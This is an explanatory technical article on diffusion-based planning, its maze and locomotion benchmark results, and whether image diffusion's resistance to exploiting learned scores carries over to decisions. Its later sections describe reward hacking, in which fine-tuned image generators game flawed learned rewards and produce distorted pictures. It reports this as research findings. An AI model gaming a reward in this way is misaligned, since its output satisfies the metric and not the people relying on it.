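# Diffusion-based planning and whether its robustness carries over from images to decisions

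## Diffusion models, planning and four meanings of robustness

A diffusion model is a generative model, a neural network that learns from examples to produce new ones like them. During training, it learns to remove noise from data. To create something new, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. The technique became famous for generating images, but it works on any array of numbers, including a record of a robot's movements. In diffusion-based planning, the model learns from such records to generate a whole course of action, which a robot or simulated agent carries out.

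*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach with a system called Diffuser. It generates trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions over time. A plan is a trajectory that the agent has not yet executed, and a diffusion planner is a diffusion model that generates multi-step trajectories for an agent to act on. A related kind of model, the diffusion policy, generates only the next action or a short run of actions from the current observation.

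Image diffusion models avoid some failures of direct optimisation against a learned score. Diffusion planners use the same methods, so they might share this advantage. Whether they do is hard to judge because "robust" can refer to at least four properties of a planner, and evidence for one is little evidence for the others.

### A point in a maze

Maze2D, a simulated task from *D4RL* by Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), is simple enough to illustrate all the terms. An agent moves a point through a two-dimensional maze towards a fixed goal. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here with two numbers for position and two for velocity. The *action* is what the agent chooses at that moment. In Maze2D, it consists of two numbers for acceleration, according to *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024). An *observation* is what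 the sensors measure of the state, and with perfect sensors it is identical to the state.

At each step the agent receives a *reward*. In the version of the task that *Diffusion Forcing* (2024) describes, the reward is 1 if the point is within a distance of 0.5 of the goal and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with a discount on later ones. The agent therefore gets a high return in this maze by reaching the goal early and staying near it.

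In most reinforcement learning, the agent acts, sees what happens and adjusts. In *offline reinforcement learning*, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) survey in a tutorial of that name, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with no new trials before deployment. For Maze2D, Fu and colleagues had a simple controller steer the point to one random goal after another. The data for the largest maze contain about four million steps, none recorded specifically to reach the test goal. An agent that has data from A to B and from B to C must work out how to get from A to C, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. D4RL is still the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning (*Minari*, 2026), so mazes like this one appear in much of the evidence on diffusion planners.

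### What a strong optimiser does to a learned model

Before diffusion planners, the obvious way to plan was *trajectory optimisation*. Write f for the dynamics, the rule by which the world turns a state and an action into the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Trajectory optimisation searches for the sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, a_T that maximises the return r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T, a_T). If f is known, well-understood algorithms can do this search. If f is unknown, a neural network can learn an approximation from recorded steps, and the same algorithms then search using the network's predictions.

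This combination often fails in practice. Suppose a learned dynamics model is right everywhere in the maze except at one thin stretch of wall, where it wrongly predicts a gap. The agent has 300 steps and receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the goal.

| Plan | Predicted return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Go round the wall, arrive at step 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Go through the "gap", arrive at step 60 | 240 | 0 |

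The optimiser selects the second plan, and the point spends the run pressed against the wall. A search over only twenty random plans would probably have missed the false gap and settled for a route that works, but a thorough search finds the gap. High average accuracy in the model gives little protection against this problem, called *exploitation*, because the optimiser selects the most favourable predictions rather than a random sample, and those include the ones that are favourable because they are wrong.

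Attackers do the same thing deliberately to image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The attacker finds the alteration by optimising against the model. A planner that optimises actions against its own learned dynamics model follows the same procedure without an attacker, and Janner and colleagues write that the resulting plans "often look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories".

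Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, measured the effect. In one test, they used a simulated chemical reactor with three valves and tried to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. They trained a network on data from conventional controllers and used gradient descent to optimise the valve settings against the network's predictions. The actual run differed widely from the predicted one and exceeded the reactor's pressure limit of 300 kPa.

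In their tests on simulated bodies, problems arose with a larger action space and a more powerful optimiser. On Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole and there is very little to control, the optimisers found nothing to exploit. On Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with a larger action space, a gradient-free search earned an average return of 10,955 by sampling many action sequences and then sampling again around the best. Adam, a more powerful, gradient-based optimiser, failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states.

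Boney and colleagues' fix was a step towards diffusion planning. They trained a second network to remove noise from recorded trajectories. This network makes large changes to plans unlike any in the record, so they used the size of the change as a penalty on the predicted return. With the penalty, Adam reached 12,796 and the gradient-free search 12,967. These averages cover only three models and five episodes, with spreads of around 3,000, so they are good evidence that Adam recovered but too noisy to rank the methods that worked. In this approach, the denoiser penalises plans proposed by a separate optimiser. Janner and colleagues made the denoiser itself the planner, hoping to leave less for an optimiser to exploit.

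### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model needs a supply of noisy data with known answers, and the *forward process* provides it. This process takes a training example x₀ and mixes in random noise, a little at a time, until nothing recognisable remains. There is no need to go through the steps one by one, because a single formula gives the noisy version at any step i:

xᵢ = √aᵢ · x₀ + √(1 − aᵢ) · ε

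Here ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and aᵢ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as i grows. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) uses 1,000 steps in its image model. The variance βᵢ of the noise added at step i rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, and aᵢ is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step i. By the last step, aᵢ is about 0.00004.

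Training then amounts to a guessing exercise with the answers at hand. The procedure draws an example, a step and a noise vector, computes xᵢ, and has the network predict the noise from xᵢ and i alone. Writing ε̂ for the prediction, the loss is the average squared error:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xᵢ, i)‖²

Many clean examples could have produced the same noisy one, so even a perfect network cannot recover the exact noise. Its best prediction is the average of the noise vectors that might have produced xᵢ. When there is a lot of noise, that average reveals only the rough outline of an example. Details become predictable later, as the noise decreases.

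Generation runs in the other direction and is called the *reverse process*. It begins with a random draw in place of x at the last step and applies the following rule until it reaches x₀, with z a fresh random draw each time (and zero at the end):

xᵢ₋₁ = (xᵢ − βᵢ / √(1 − aᵢ) · ε̂) / √(1 − βᵢ) + √βᵢ · z

An example with a single number shows the size of these steps. Let x₀ be 0.5, the point's horizontal position at some moment, on a scale from −1 to 1. At step 207 of the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, aᵢ is about 0.64, so the two square roots in the first formula are 0.8 and 0.6. If the noise is 1.0, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. A network that predicts the noise correctly has in effect recovered the original, since (1.0 − 0.6 × 1.0) / 0.8 = 0.5. The reverse process still moves gradually. With βᵢ at about 0.0042, one step moves the value from 1.000 to 0.995 and then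 adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.065. The network makes a new prediction from the result, and the process repeats for the remaining 206 steps. For a trajectory, each step updates every number at every moment of the plan together.

There is another way to read the network's output, which later arguments about robustness rely on. The *score* of a distribution is the gradient of its log density, ∇ log p(x). Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, describe it as a field of arrows, each pointing in the direction in which the data become more likely fastest. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, the score of the noisy data equals minus the expected noise divided by the noise level. In the example above the noise level is 0.6, so if the network predicts 1.0 the score is −1.0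 / 0.6, or about −1.7. The minus sign means that likelier positions lie below 1.0, back towards 0.5. Denoising is therefore a walk along learned arrows with some random jitter. (The score is unrelated to the marks that a reward model hands out, although both words are in common use.)

The score is learned from data, so it is less reliable where examples are scarce. A maze trajectory of 100 steps contains 600 numbers, and nearly every way of filling them in describes a point that teleports or passes through walls. The possible trajectories occupy a thin region of that 600-dimensional space, called the *data manifold*, and far from it there are few or no training examples. In a toy experiment with two clusters of data, Song and Ermon found that the learned score was reliable only close to the cluster centres. They therefore trained on many noise levels, since heavy noise scatters examples across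 the empty regions. This helps samples that start as pure noise reach the manifold, but it doesn't guarantee that a sample will return if something other than that noise pushes it away.

On its own, the diffusion model in a planner imitates its training data, both good and bad. To get plans with a high return, the designer usually adds a *guide*, a learned function that scores trajectories and steers the denoising towards high scores. The *guidance scale* is a number that sets how strongly the guide steers the denoising.

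### Four properties under one name

*Resistance to exploitation of the guide* means that stronger guidance does not raise the return the guide predicts for a plan while lowering the real return from executing it. In the maze, a guide might overrate routes that cut a certain corner. At a high guidance scale, the planner then draws a path straight through the wall. No agent can execute this *artifact plan*, even though the sensors work and the maze has not changed. The guide's error misleads the planner as the false gap in the dynamics model did. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, name inaccurate guidance as the primary cause of infeasible plans.

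Suppose instead that the guide is flawless but the position sensor places the point 0.3 units too far left, on the other side of a thin wall. Diffuser fixes the observed state as the first state of the plan throughout denoising, so it will produce a smooth and valid route from the wrong position. *Resistance to corrupted inputs* means that for any false observation within a stated distance of the truth, the real return drops by no more than a stated amount. The definition covers the worst case, which matters because a planner may perform well under random sensor noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the distortion.

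*Resistance to compounding error* concerns what happens after planning. A controller has this property if small errors at each step add up to a deviation that stays small over the whole run. Suppose the motor delivers 2 per cent less push than the plan calls for. The difference is invisible after one step, but after a hundred the point is beside a doorway instead of in it. No recorded trajectory visits that spot, so the next action is a poor guess that takes the point further away. Janner and colleagues make a related but separate claim, that Diffuser avoids the errors that accumulate when a one-step dynamics model predicts a long future from its own predictions. Those errors are inside the plan, and even a perfectly consistent plan can differ from the motion that results when it is executed.

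Finally, a plan can fail because someone moved a wall after data collection ended, even if the guide was right about the old maze and the sensor and motor are accurate. *Resistance to distribution shift* means that the return stays close to its former level when the world differs from the training data by a stated amount. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning also use "distribution shift" more broadly. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for instance, applies it when a new policy visits states missing from the data, even if the world has not changed. To keep the four properties distinct, it is best to reserve the term for changes in the world and to count unfamiliar states that the agent reaches through its own mistakes as compounding error.

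A system can have any one of these properties without the others. A planner with its guidance scale set to zero has no guide to exploit, but it still fails when a wall is moved. An agent that plays back a memorised sequence of actions without observing anything is immune to false sensor readings but cannot correct drift. The usual remedy for drift is *receding-horizon control*, which means executing only the first part of a plan, observing, and planning again. But each new observation can introduce another sensor error. Replanning can also make exploitation worse. Boney and colleagues report this for Half-cheetah, where each new search started from the previous solution and so optimised it further against the same flawed model.

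## How a diffusion model makes a plan

### A plan laid out like a picture

An image generator works on a grid of pixels, with a few numbers for the colour of each. For Diffuser, Janner and colleagues lay out a trajectory τ as a grid too. Each column is one timestep, with the state on top and the action below:

```
τ =  s₀  s₁  s₂  …  s_T
     a₀  a₁  a₂  …  a_T
```

In Maze2D, each column of the plan holds six numbers. The plan for the largest maze has 384 columns, or 2,304 numbers, about as many as a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels.

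The denoising network is a U-Net, a common architecture for image diffusion models. An image U-Net slides small filters across the picture in both directions, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the frame. Diffuser's filters slide only along the time axis, because a left turn is the same manoeuvre at step 10 and at step 200, but position and velocity are not interchangeable. The filters work on an array of any width, so the designer can get a longer plan from a trained network by starting from a wider array of noise.

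A conventional dynamics model predicts states in order, the second from the first and the third from the second. Diffuser denoises all the columns together, as an image model denoises the sky and the ground together. Janner and colleagues chose this design because a good decision depends on what comes later. Which way the point should turn at the first junction depends on where the goal is, so the model needs information about the end of the plan to choose its beginning.

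Within a single denoising step, though, each column changes only in response to nearby columns, earlier and later. An image filter likewise covers only a small patch of pixels, its *receptive field*. One step can repair a local fault, such as a position that jumps further than the velocity allows, and over many steps the repairs spread until the whole plan is connected. Working locally also lets the model join familiar segments into routes absent from the recorded data. Local repairs do not rule out a smooth path through a wall, because the array has no row for walls. *CHD* (2025), a paper on a hierarchical planner, notes that a planner trained on this data has to infer the open routes from the recorded paths.

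### Steering the denoising

The Maze2D recordings show trips between random places, so a plan sampled from the model alone is a plausible trip to nowhere in particular. To get a useful one, Diffuser samples from an adjusted distribution:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) · h(τ)

Here p(τ) is the diffusion model's distribution, which is high for trajectories that resemble the data, and h(τ) is a weight that is high for trajectories that suit the task. For pictures, p might be high for anything that looks like a photograph and h for anything that a classifier recognises as a dog. Their product would then be high for photographs of dogs.

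Because h is separate from p, one trained model can serve several tasks. Janner and colleagues trained a single Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations of a robot arm stacking blocks, then used it for three stacking tasks by changing only h. It averaged 54.4 on a scale where 100 is a perfectly executed stack. CQL, the better of two earlier offline reinforcement learning methods, averaged 8.1.

When the task is to collect reward, h(τ) = exp(α · J(τ)), where J is the guide's prediction of the return and α is the guidance scale. The exponential gives the guide a lot of influence. Suppose a guide makes the same mistake as the dynamics model in the earlier maze example, predicting a return of 240 for the route through the false gap and 100 for the way round. With α at 0.1, h is exp(14), or about 1.2 million, times larger for the route through the gap. To keep the planner out of the wall, the diffusion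 model must rate that route more than a million times less likely than the way round. With α at 1, the ratio between the two values of h rises to about 6 × 10^60.

The guide is a second network, with the structure of the first half of the U-Net and a single number as its output. It learns to predict returns from noisy versions of the recorded trajectories, since it will have to score half-finished plans. At each denoising step, the diffusion model computes the mean μ of the next, slightly cleaner plan. The planner then works out how the predicted return would change with each number in μ, and shifts the mean in the direction that raises it:

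τᵢ₋₁ ~ N(μ + αΣ∇J(μ), Σ)

Σ is the variance of the noise that the step adds. In the one-number example above, an unguided step moved the position from 1.000 to 0.995 and added noise with a variance of 0.0042. Suppose the guide predicts that the return rises by 50 for every unit the point moves to the right. With α at 0.1, the guide shifts the mean by 0.1 × 0.0042 × 50 = 0.021, from 0.995 to 1.016. This shift to the right is about four times as large as the denoiser's shift of 0.005 to the left. Σ shrinks as denoising proceeds, so for a given gradient the guide moves the plan most in the early steps, when the plan is still mostly noise.

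Dhariwal and Nichol introduced this method for images in 2021 under the name *classifier guidance*. They used the gradient of a classifier trained on noisy images to nudge the pixels towards a label such as "dog". Diffuser replaces the classifier with a return predictor. In both cases the shifted steps only approximate sampling from p(τ)h(τ), and the approximation needs h to be smooth. The right guidance scale also varies. Janner and colleagues used 0.1 for nearly all tasks but 0.0001 for one data set with a one-legged hopping robot, and they had to lower the scale when they shortened the plans.

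A plan must meet some requirements exactly. It has to begin at the agent's current state, and in a maze it has to end at the goal. Diffuser enforces these requirements with *inpainting*, a technique that image models use to fill a hole in a photograph. Inpainting restores the known pixels after every denoising step, and the model adapts the rest to fit them. Diffuser similarly restores the observed state in the first column and, in a maze, the goal in the last. In the formula, h is zero for every trajectory that violates a constraint.

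Diffuser fixes the start of every plan in this way, even when it uses a return predictor. In Maze2D, Janner and colleagues fixed both the start and the goal and used no return predictor, so the maze scores don't show whether a planner exploits errors in its return predictor.

### From plan to action

Diffuser normally uses receding-horizon control, generating a new plan from fresh noise after every action. Image generators don't need to do this, because the task is finished once the picture is made. Replanning takes a lot of compute because each plan requires many passes through the network, with 20 denoising steps for the walking and running tasks and 100 for block stacking.

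To save time, Janner and colleagues also tried adding a little noise to the previous plan and then removing the noise, much as an image model can rework an existing picture without starting over. On one walking task, this let them cut the number of denoising steps to a tenth with little loss in performance.

In the maze experiments, Diffuser planned once and the agent followed that plan from start to finish. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) later tested a replanning version of Diffuser on mazes and found it no better than following a single plan.

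### Variants

**Decision Diffuser**, introduced in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022), removed the separate guide. During training, the model receives each recorded trajectory's return as an extra input, scaled so that the best return is 1. When planning, the agent sets this input to 1 to request a trajectory with that return.

Most of the recorded trajectories are mediocre, so asking is not enough, and Decision Diffuser amplifies the request by *classifier-free guidance*, another technique from image generation. During training, the procedure sometimes leaves the return out, so that one network learns to predict the noise ε̂ both with the requested return y and without it (∅). A 2026 reimplementation in *Muninn* (2026), a paper on speeding up such planners, leaves it out a quarter of the time. Each denoising step then uses

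ε̂ = ε̂(∅) + ω · (ε̂(y) − ε̂(∅))

where ω is the guidance scale. At 0 the model ignores the request, at 1 it makes an ordinary conditional prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates the difference that the request makes. *Muninn* sets ω to 1.6. In the one-number example, a noise prediction of 1.0 corresponded to a clean position of 0.5. If the prediction with the request is 0.8, the corresponding position is 0.65. With ω at 1.6 the combined prediction is 0.68 and the position 0.74, further along than the network predicts under either condition.

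Ajay and colleagues wanted to avoid learning a value function, which estimates the return still to come from a given state and is often unstable to train. Their design has no separate return predictor whose errors planning could exploit, but a large ω can still push a plan away from the data by extrapolating beyond what the network learned. A fixed target return can also be unrealistic. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* that the target stays the same while the return still available to an agent changes as the task proceeds.

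Decision Diffuser also generates states only. Actions are harder to model, Ajay and colleagues argue, because they may be discrete and because the torques at a robot's joints change abruptly from moment to moment. A small second network, the *inverse dynamics model*, looks at two successive planned states and predicts the action that leads from one to the other:

aₜ = f(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

In a study of more than 6,000 trained models, Lu and colleagues compared planners that generate actions with planners that infer them. The choice made little difference in Maze2D, but inferring actions was clearly better for a simulated robot arm in a kitchen and a four-legged robot in a maze, both of which have more joints to coordinate.

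The extra input can be a constraint on where a trajectory ends instead of a return. In one example from Ajay and colleagues, the model learned from two sets of trajectories, one ending inside a large circle and the other ending outside a smaller circle with the same centre. When the two conditions were combined, the model generated trajectories that ended in the ring between the circles.

**Hierarchical planners.** A long plan is a large array, and most of its columns are routine. *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (2024) uses a high-level model to generate a sparse plan of subgoals and a low-level model to fill in the steps between each neighbouring pair. Once the subgoals are set, the low-level segments do not depend on one another, so the planner can generate them all at the same time. In the version that *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) uses for comparison,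 the subgoals are J steps apart, so if J is 16, for example, the high-level plan for a 384-step route has only 24 columns. Some image generators work similarly, producing a small picture first and adding detail as they enlarge it.

Lu and colleagues found that skipping steps helps even without a low-level model. Planners that generated only every m-th state did better in almost all their tests, with the inverse dynamics model choosing the actions that lead to the next planned state.

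**Generate-and-select planners** use the diffusion model to generate several plans without steering it towards high return. A *critic*, a network that predicts the return of a finished plan, then picks one. Users of image generators do the same when they request several pictures and keep the best. Diffusion Veteran, the planner Lu and colleagues recommend, combines this approach with sparse, state-only plans and an inverse dynamics model. In most of their tests, selection did better than guidance. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) improves only the selection step.

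Generating more candidate plans does not always help. In the maze experiments of *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning*, a random search over Diffuser's plans did no better than a single plan. A tree search, which branches systematically, did much better with roughly the same number of denoising steps.

**Diffusion policies.** *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) distinguishes planners from policies by their horizon. A planner models the current step and the next H steps, while a policy models only the current action. Inpainting can require a planner to be at the goal at step 384, but a policy has no future states to constrain, so any foresight has to come from its training. In offline reinforcement learning, that usually means training the policy both to imitate the data and to choose actions that a learned value function rates highly.

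*Diffusion Forcing* gives each timestep its own noise level, so the model can finish denoising the next action while the distant future is still mostly noise. The same trained model acts as a policy when the lookahead is short and as a planner when it is long.

Researchers still use all of these designs. *P3* (2026) generates states and actions jointly for a maze, in segments of 64 steps, and fixes the goal in every column instead of only the last. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) returns part of the work to a conventional optimiser and uses a diffusion model for prior knowledge of what good trajectories look like. Unlike Diffuser, its model also receives the wall positions.

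*Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planner that generates its plans as video. Given an image of the present scene and one of the desired result, the system generates short, overlapping clips that lead from the first to the second. At each denoising step, it compares the model's current estimates of the clean clips and pushes the last frame of each towards the first frame of the next. An inverse dynamics model then turns the finished sequence into robot actions. According to the paper, most earlier diffusion planners worked with simple states and produced two-dimensional paths.

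### What the maze scores show

Results on D4RL appear as a normalised score, which Fu and colleagues define as

100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

An agent that acts at random scores 0. In Maze2D, the "expert" that scores 100 is the hand-designed controller that collected the data. If random actions earn a reward of 5 and the controller earns 105, an agent that earns 128.5 scores 123.5. Scores can exceed 100 because they are not success rates and the controller does not take the best possible route.

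Janner and colleagues compared Diffuser with IQL, an offline reinforcement learning method that learns a value function instead of planning, and with MPPI, a trajectory optimiser. MPPI samples many random variations on a sequence of actions, simulates each one, and averages them, giving more weight to those with higher returns. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2023) re-evaluated Diffuser with 1,000 runs per maze.

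| Maze | MPPI | IQL | Diffuser (Janner and colleagues) | Diffuser (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Maze (smallest) | 33.2 | 47.4 | 113.9 | 108.6 |
| Medium | 10.2 | 34.9 | 121.5 | 129.8 |
| Large | 5.1 | 58.6 | 123.0 | 123.5 |

Diffuser's scores in the two evaluations differ by up to 8 points, a small gap compared with its lead over MPPI. Lee and colleagues list the same MPPI scores as the original paper, to the decimal, so they probably copied them instead of running MPPI again.

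Janner and colleagues state that MPPI used the true dynamics, so the gap does not prove that a diffusion planner resists the exploitation that ruins optimisation through a learned model. They present MPPI's low scores as evidence of how hard long-horizon planning is even with perfect predictions. The goal can be hundreds of steps away, and there is no reward until the point gets there. If none of the sampled sequences reaches the goal, they all score zero and MPPI cannot tell which way to go. Rewarding progress towards the goal does not fully solve this, since the straight line to the goal often leads into a wall, as *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* notes of its own maze.

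Diffuser also had an advantage over MPPI because it could learn from millions of steps of competent navigation, recorded from a controller that followed planned waypoints to each goal. MPPI had to find its way by trial and error. The result shows that a diffusion model can turn such recordings into routes to a chosen goal. It can also plan routes to new goals without retraining. When Janner and colleagues moved the goal at random between runs, Diffuser averaged 129.4, while IQL fell from an average of 47.0 to 16.9.

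According to *Diffusion Forcing*, Diffuser's code for the mazes ignores the actions in the plan. A hand-written controller steers the agent from one planned state to the next, pushing harder the further the agent is from its target. When the agent executed the generated actions instead, its score dropped sharply because those actions did not lead to the states paired with them in the plan. The maze scores therefore measure the planned path together with a controller that corrects deviations, and they give little evidence of whether Diffuser itself prevents errors from building up.

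D4RL's locomotion tasks, where simulated bodies run, hop or walk, allow a fairer comparison with learned dynamics models. Diffuser used the return predictor here and replanned as it went. It averaged 77.5 over nine data sets, against 47.8 for MBOP, which plans with a learned dynamics model, and 77.0 for IQL, which does no planning. MBOP beat Diffuser on one of the half-cheetah data sets, 105.9 to 88.9. MBOP's scores come from its own paper, and it differs from Diffuser in too many ways to attribute the gap between them to model exploitation.

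Janner and colleagues also tried using Diffuser as the dynamics model inside optimisers such as MPPI, and the combination did no better than random actions. They conclude that Diffuser works well because it combines modelling with planning, not because it predicts more accurately. That fits the idea that conventional optimisers exploit errors in learned models. A more mundane explanation is that Diffuser learned to generate trajectories like those in its training data, and the random action sequences that MPPI tests may be too different for its predictions to be meaningful.

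Lu and colleagues collected later results that give context for the maze scores. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze, and in Kitchen, a robot arm opens doors and moves objects. For both tasks, 100 is an estimate of the highest possible score.

| Method | Type | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | No diffusion | 48.7 | 57.1 | 47.0 |
| Diffuser | Planner, states and actions | 54.1 | 13.3 | 119.5 |
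| Decision Diffuser | Planner, states only | 65.8 | 3.0 | – |
| Diffusion Veteran | Planner, generate-and-select | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |
| Diffusion-QL | Policy | 60.3 | 80.5 | 159.8 |

Lu and colleagues took all but the Diffusion Veteran scores from other papers, so small differences mean little, but two large ones matter. Diffuser did well in Maze2D but scored far below IQL in AntMaze. Diffusion-QL, a policy that generates one action at a time, beat Diffuser by 40 points in Maze2D and came within 4 points of the best planner, so a high score in Maze2D does not require generating a plan.

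## What robustness diffusion models show with images

### DeepDream and guided diffusion

In 2015, engineers at Google released DeepDream, a program that repeatedly changes a picture's pixels in whatever direction most strengthens a chosen response inside an image classifier, while the classifier stays fixed. It made eyes and dog faces appear in photographs of clouds. When the engineers started from random noise and aimed for a particular object, the method worked poorly until they added a rule that neighbouring pixels should be correlated, as they are in photographs.

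Without such a rule, gradient ascent exploits the classifier, just as the optimiser exploited the false gap in the maze. It finds pixel arrays that look like nothing but get very high scores.

Guided diffusion uses the same kind of gradient but adds another. With w for the guidance scale, the two methods move a picture x towards a label y along these directions:

Gradient ascent: ∇ log p(y | x)

Guided diffusion: ∇ log p(x) + w · ∇ log p(y | x)

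The extra term is the score, which the diffusion model learned from real pictures. If a change makes the label "dog" more probable but the picture less like a photograph, the two terms oppose each other. The rule about neighbouring pixels was a crude, hand-written substitute for this term. Diffusion also starts from heavy noise, which tends to mask the faint pixel patterns that adversarial examples depend on, so early on the classifier mostly influences broad shapes.

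The extra term makes unrealistic pictures less likely without ruling them out. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, work out how much it helps in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a single number describes each picture, such as how saturated its colours are. In the training data this number has mean 0 and variance 1. A flawed reward, r(x) = −(x − 3)², is highest at 3, a value that almost no training picture reaches. Gradient ascent on the reward goes to 3 from any starting point. Guidance is supposed to sample from

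p̃(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ · r(x))

which has the same form as Diffuser's adjusted distribution, with λ as the guidance scale. Putting these numbers into Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas gives the following means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| λ | Exact guidance | Guidance with the usual approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 (0.82) | 1.27 (0.78) |
| 1 | 2.00 (0.58) | 3.23 (0.37) |
| 4 | 2.67 (0.33) | 3.62 (0.02) |

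With exact guidance, the learned distribution keeps the samples from reaching 3, but this effect weakens as λ grows. The approximation that most practical systems use is much worse. At a scale of 4, it produces nearly identical samples that overshoot the reward's maximum.

The error comes from how these systems handle uncertainty. A half-denoised picture could still become many different clean pictures, and exact guidance needs the average of exp(λr) over all of them. Calculating that average requires too much computation, so practical systems estimate it from a few samples, often only one. With one sample, the guidance reduces to the gradient of the average reward and is too strong while the outcome is still uncertain. Diffuser's return predictor should give much the same formula, because it learns to predict average returns from noisy trajectories.

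The benefit of taking more samples grows very slowly. In this Gaussian setting, the result with k samples differs from the one-sample result by at most a constant times √(log k). Dandapanthula and Boffi instead propose weakening the guidance in the early steps, which eliminates the error when the data follow a single Gaussian with equal variance in all directions.

Guidance can also fail to choose between separate groups of pictures. If two groups are equally common and the reward is constant within each but higher in one, the reward's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so practical guidance produces a picture from the better group only half the time. Generating n pictures and keeping the one with the highest reward, as generate-and-select planners do with plans, gives a picture from the better group with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 94 per cent for four pictures.

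### Strong guidance and learned rewards

Image generators show similar failures in practice. Raising the guidance scale makes a picture match its prompt more closely, but Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, report that a high scale often leads to oversaturated colours and unrealistic artifacts. They studied this problem in several versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators, and trace it to redundant information that builds up in the low frequencies, the gradual changes of colour and brightness across a picture. The problem arises with classifier-free guidance, which Decision Diffuser also uses, so a high scale can do harm even without a separate guide.

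Fine-tuning can do more damage than guidance. Guidance leaves the diffusion model as it is and adds a push. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning changes the model's own weights so that its pictures earn a higher reward, which can wear away the learned distribution that kept samples realistic. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the fine-tuned model's distribution has moved from the original. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible result is

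p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

This is the guidance formula with 1/β in place of λ. A weak penalty has the same effect as a high guidance scale, and with no penalty the objective no longer includes the original distribution.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on the reward from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. They also scored the pictures with HPSv3, a model that predicts human preference and was not used in the training, and measured how much pictures for the same prompt differed.

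| Model | GenEval (the reward) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Fine-tuned, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, the model became very good at satisfying the detector while its pictures grew noisy, with blurred backgrounds. The KL penalty prevented this and even raised the preference score, but the model gained only about half as much reward in the same number of steps. (The run with the penalty also left out a normalisation step. Leaving out that step alone changed little, with a GenEval score of 0.94 and an HPSv3 score of 6.91.)

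GARDO, the method He and colleagues propose, applies the penalty only to pictures whose reward looks suspicious, which are the roughly 10 per cent that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. It also updates the reference model during training and favours pictures that are both good and unusual. GARDO recovered the full GenEval gain and most of the lost preference score.

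Other work describes the same damage in different terms. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes *semantic collapse*, where the content becomes unrecognisable, from *diversity collapse*, where the pictures become too alike. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting among the artifacts that appear when models optimise predictors of human preference.

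The rewards are part of the problem. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one visibly distorted one. HPS, an earlier predictor of human preference from the same family as HPSv3, scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. A popular aesthetic score was higher for the distorted picture in 118. Hong and colleagues then fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an image generator that does not use diffusion, and found warped objects and duplicated limbs under every reward they tried. The weakness is therefore not specific to diffusion models. Their result is also a reason for caution about the HPSv3 figures above, since a learned preference predictor can miss faults that people would see.

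Human judgements are more favourable to moderate fine-tuning. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, studied the same image model and GenEval reward, but used a published version trained with a small KL penalty. On prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, a single picture from the fine-tuned model was correct 92 per cent of the time. People found a correct picture among eight from the original model for only 52 per cent of these prompts, so the improvement is too large to be just an artefact of the reward.

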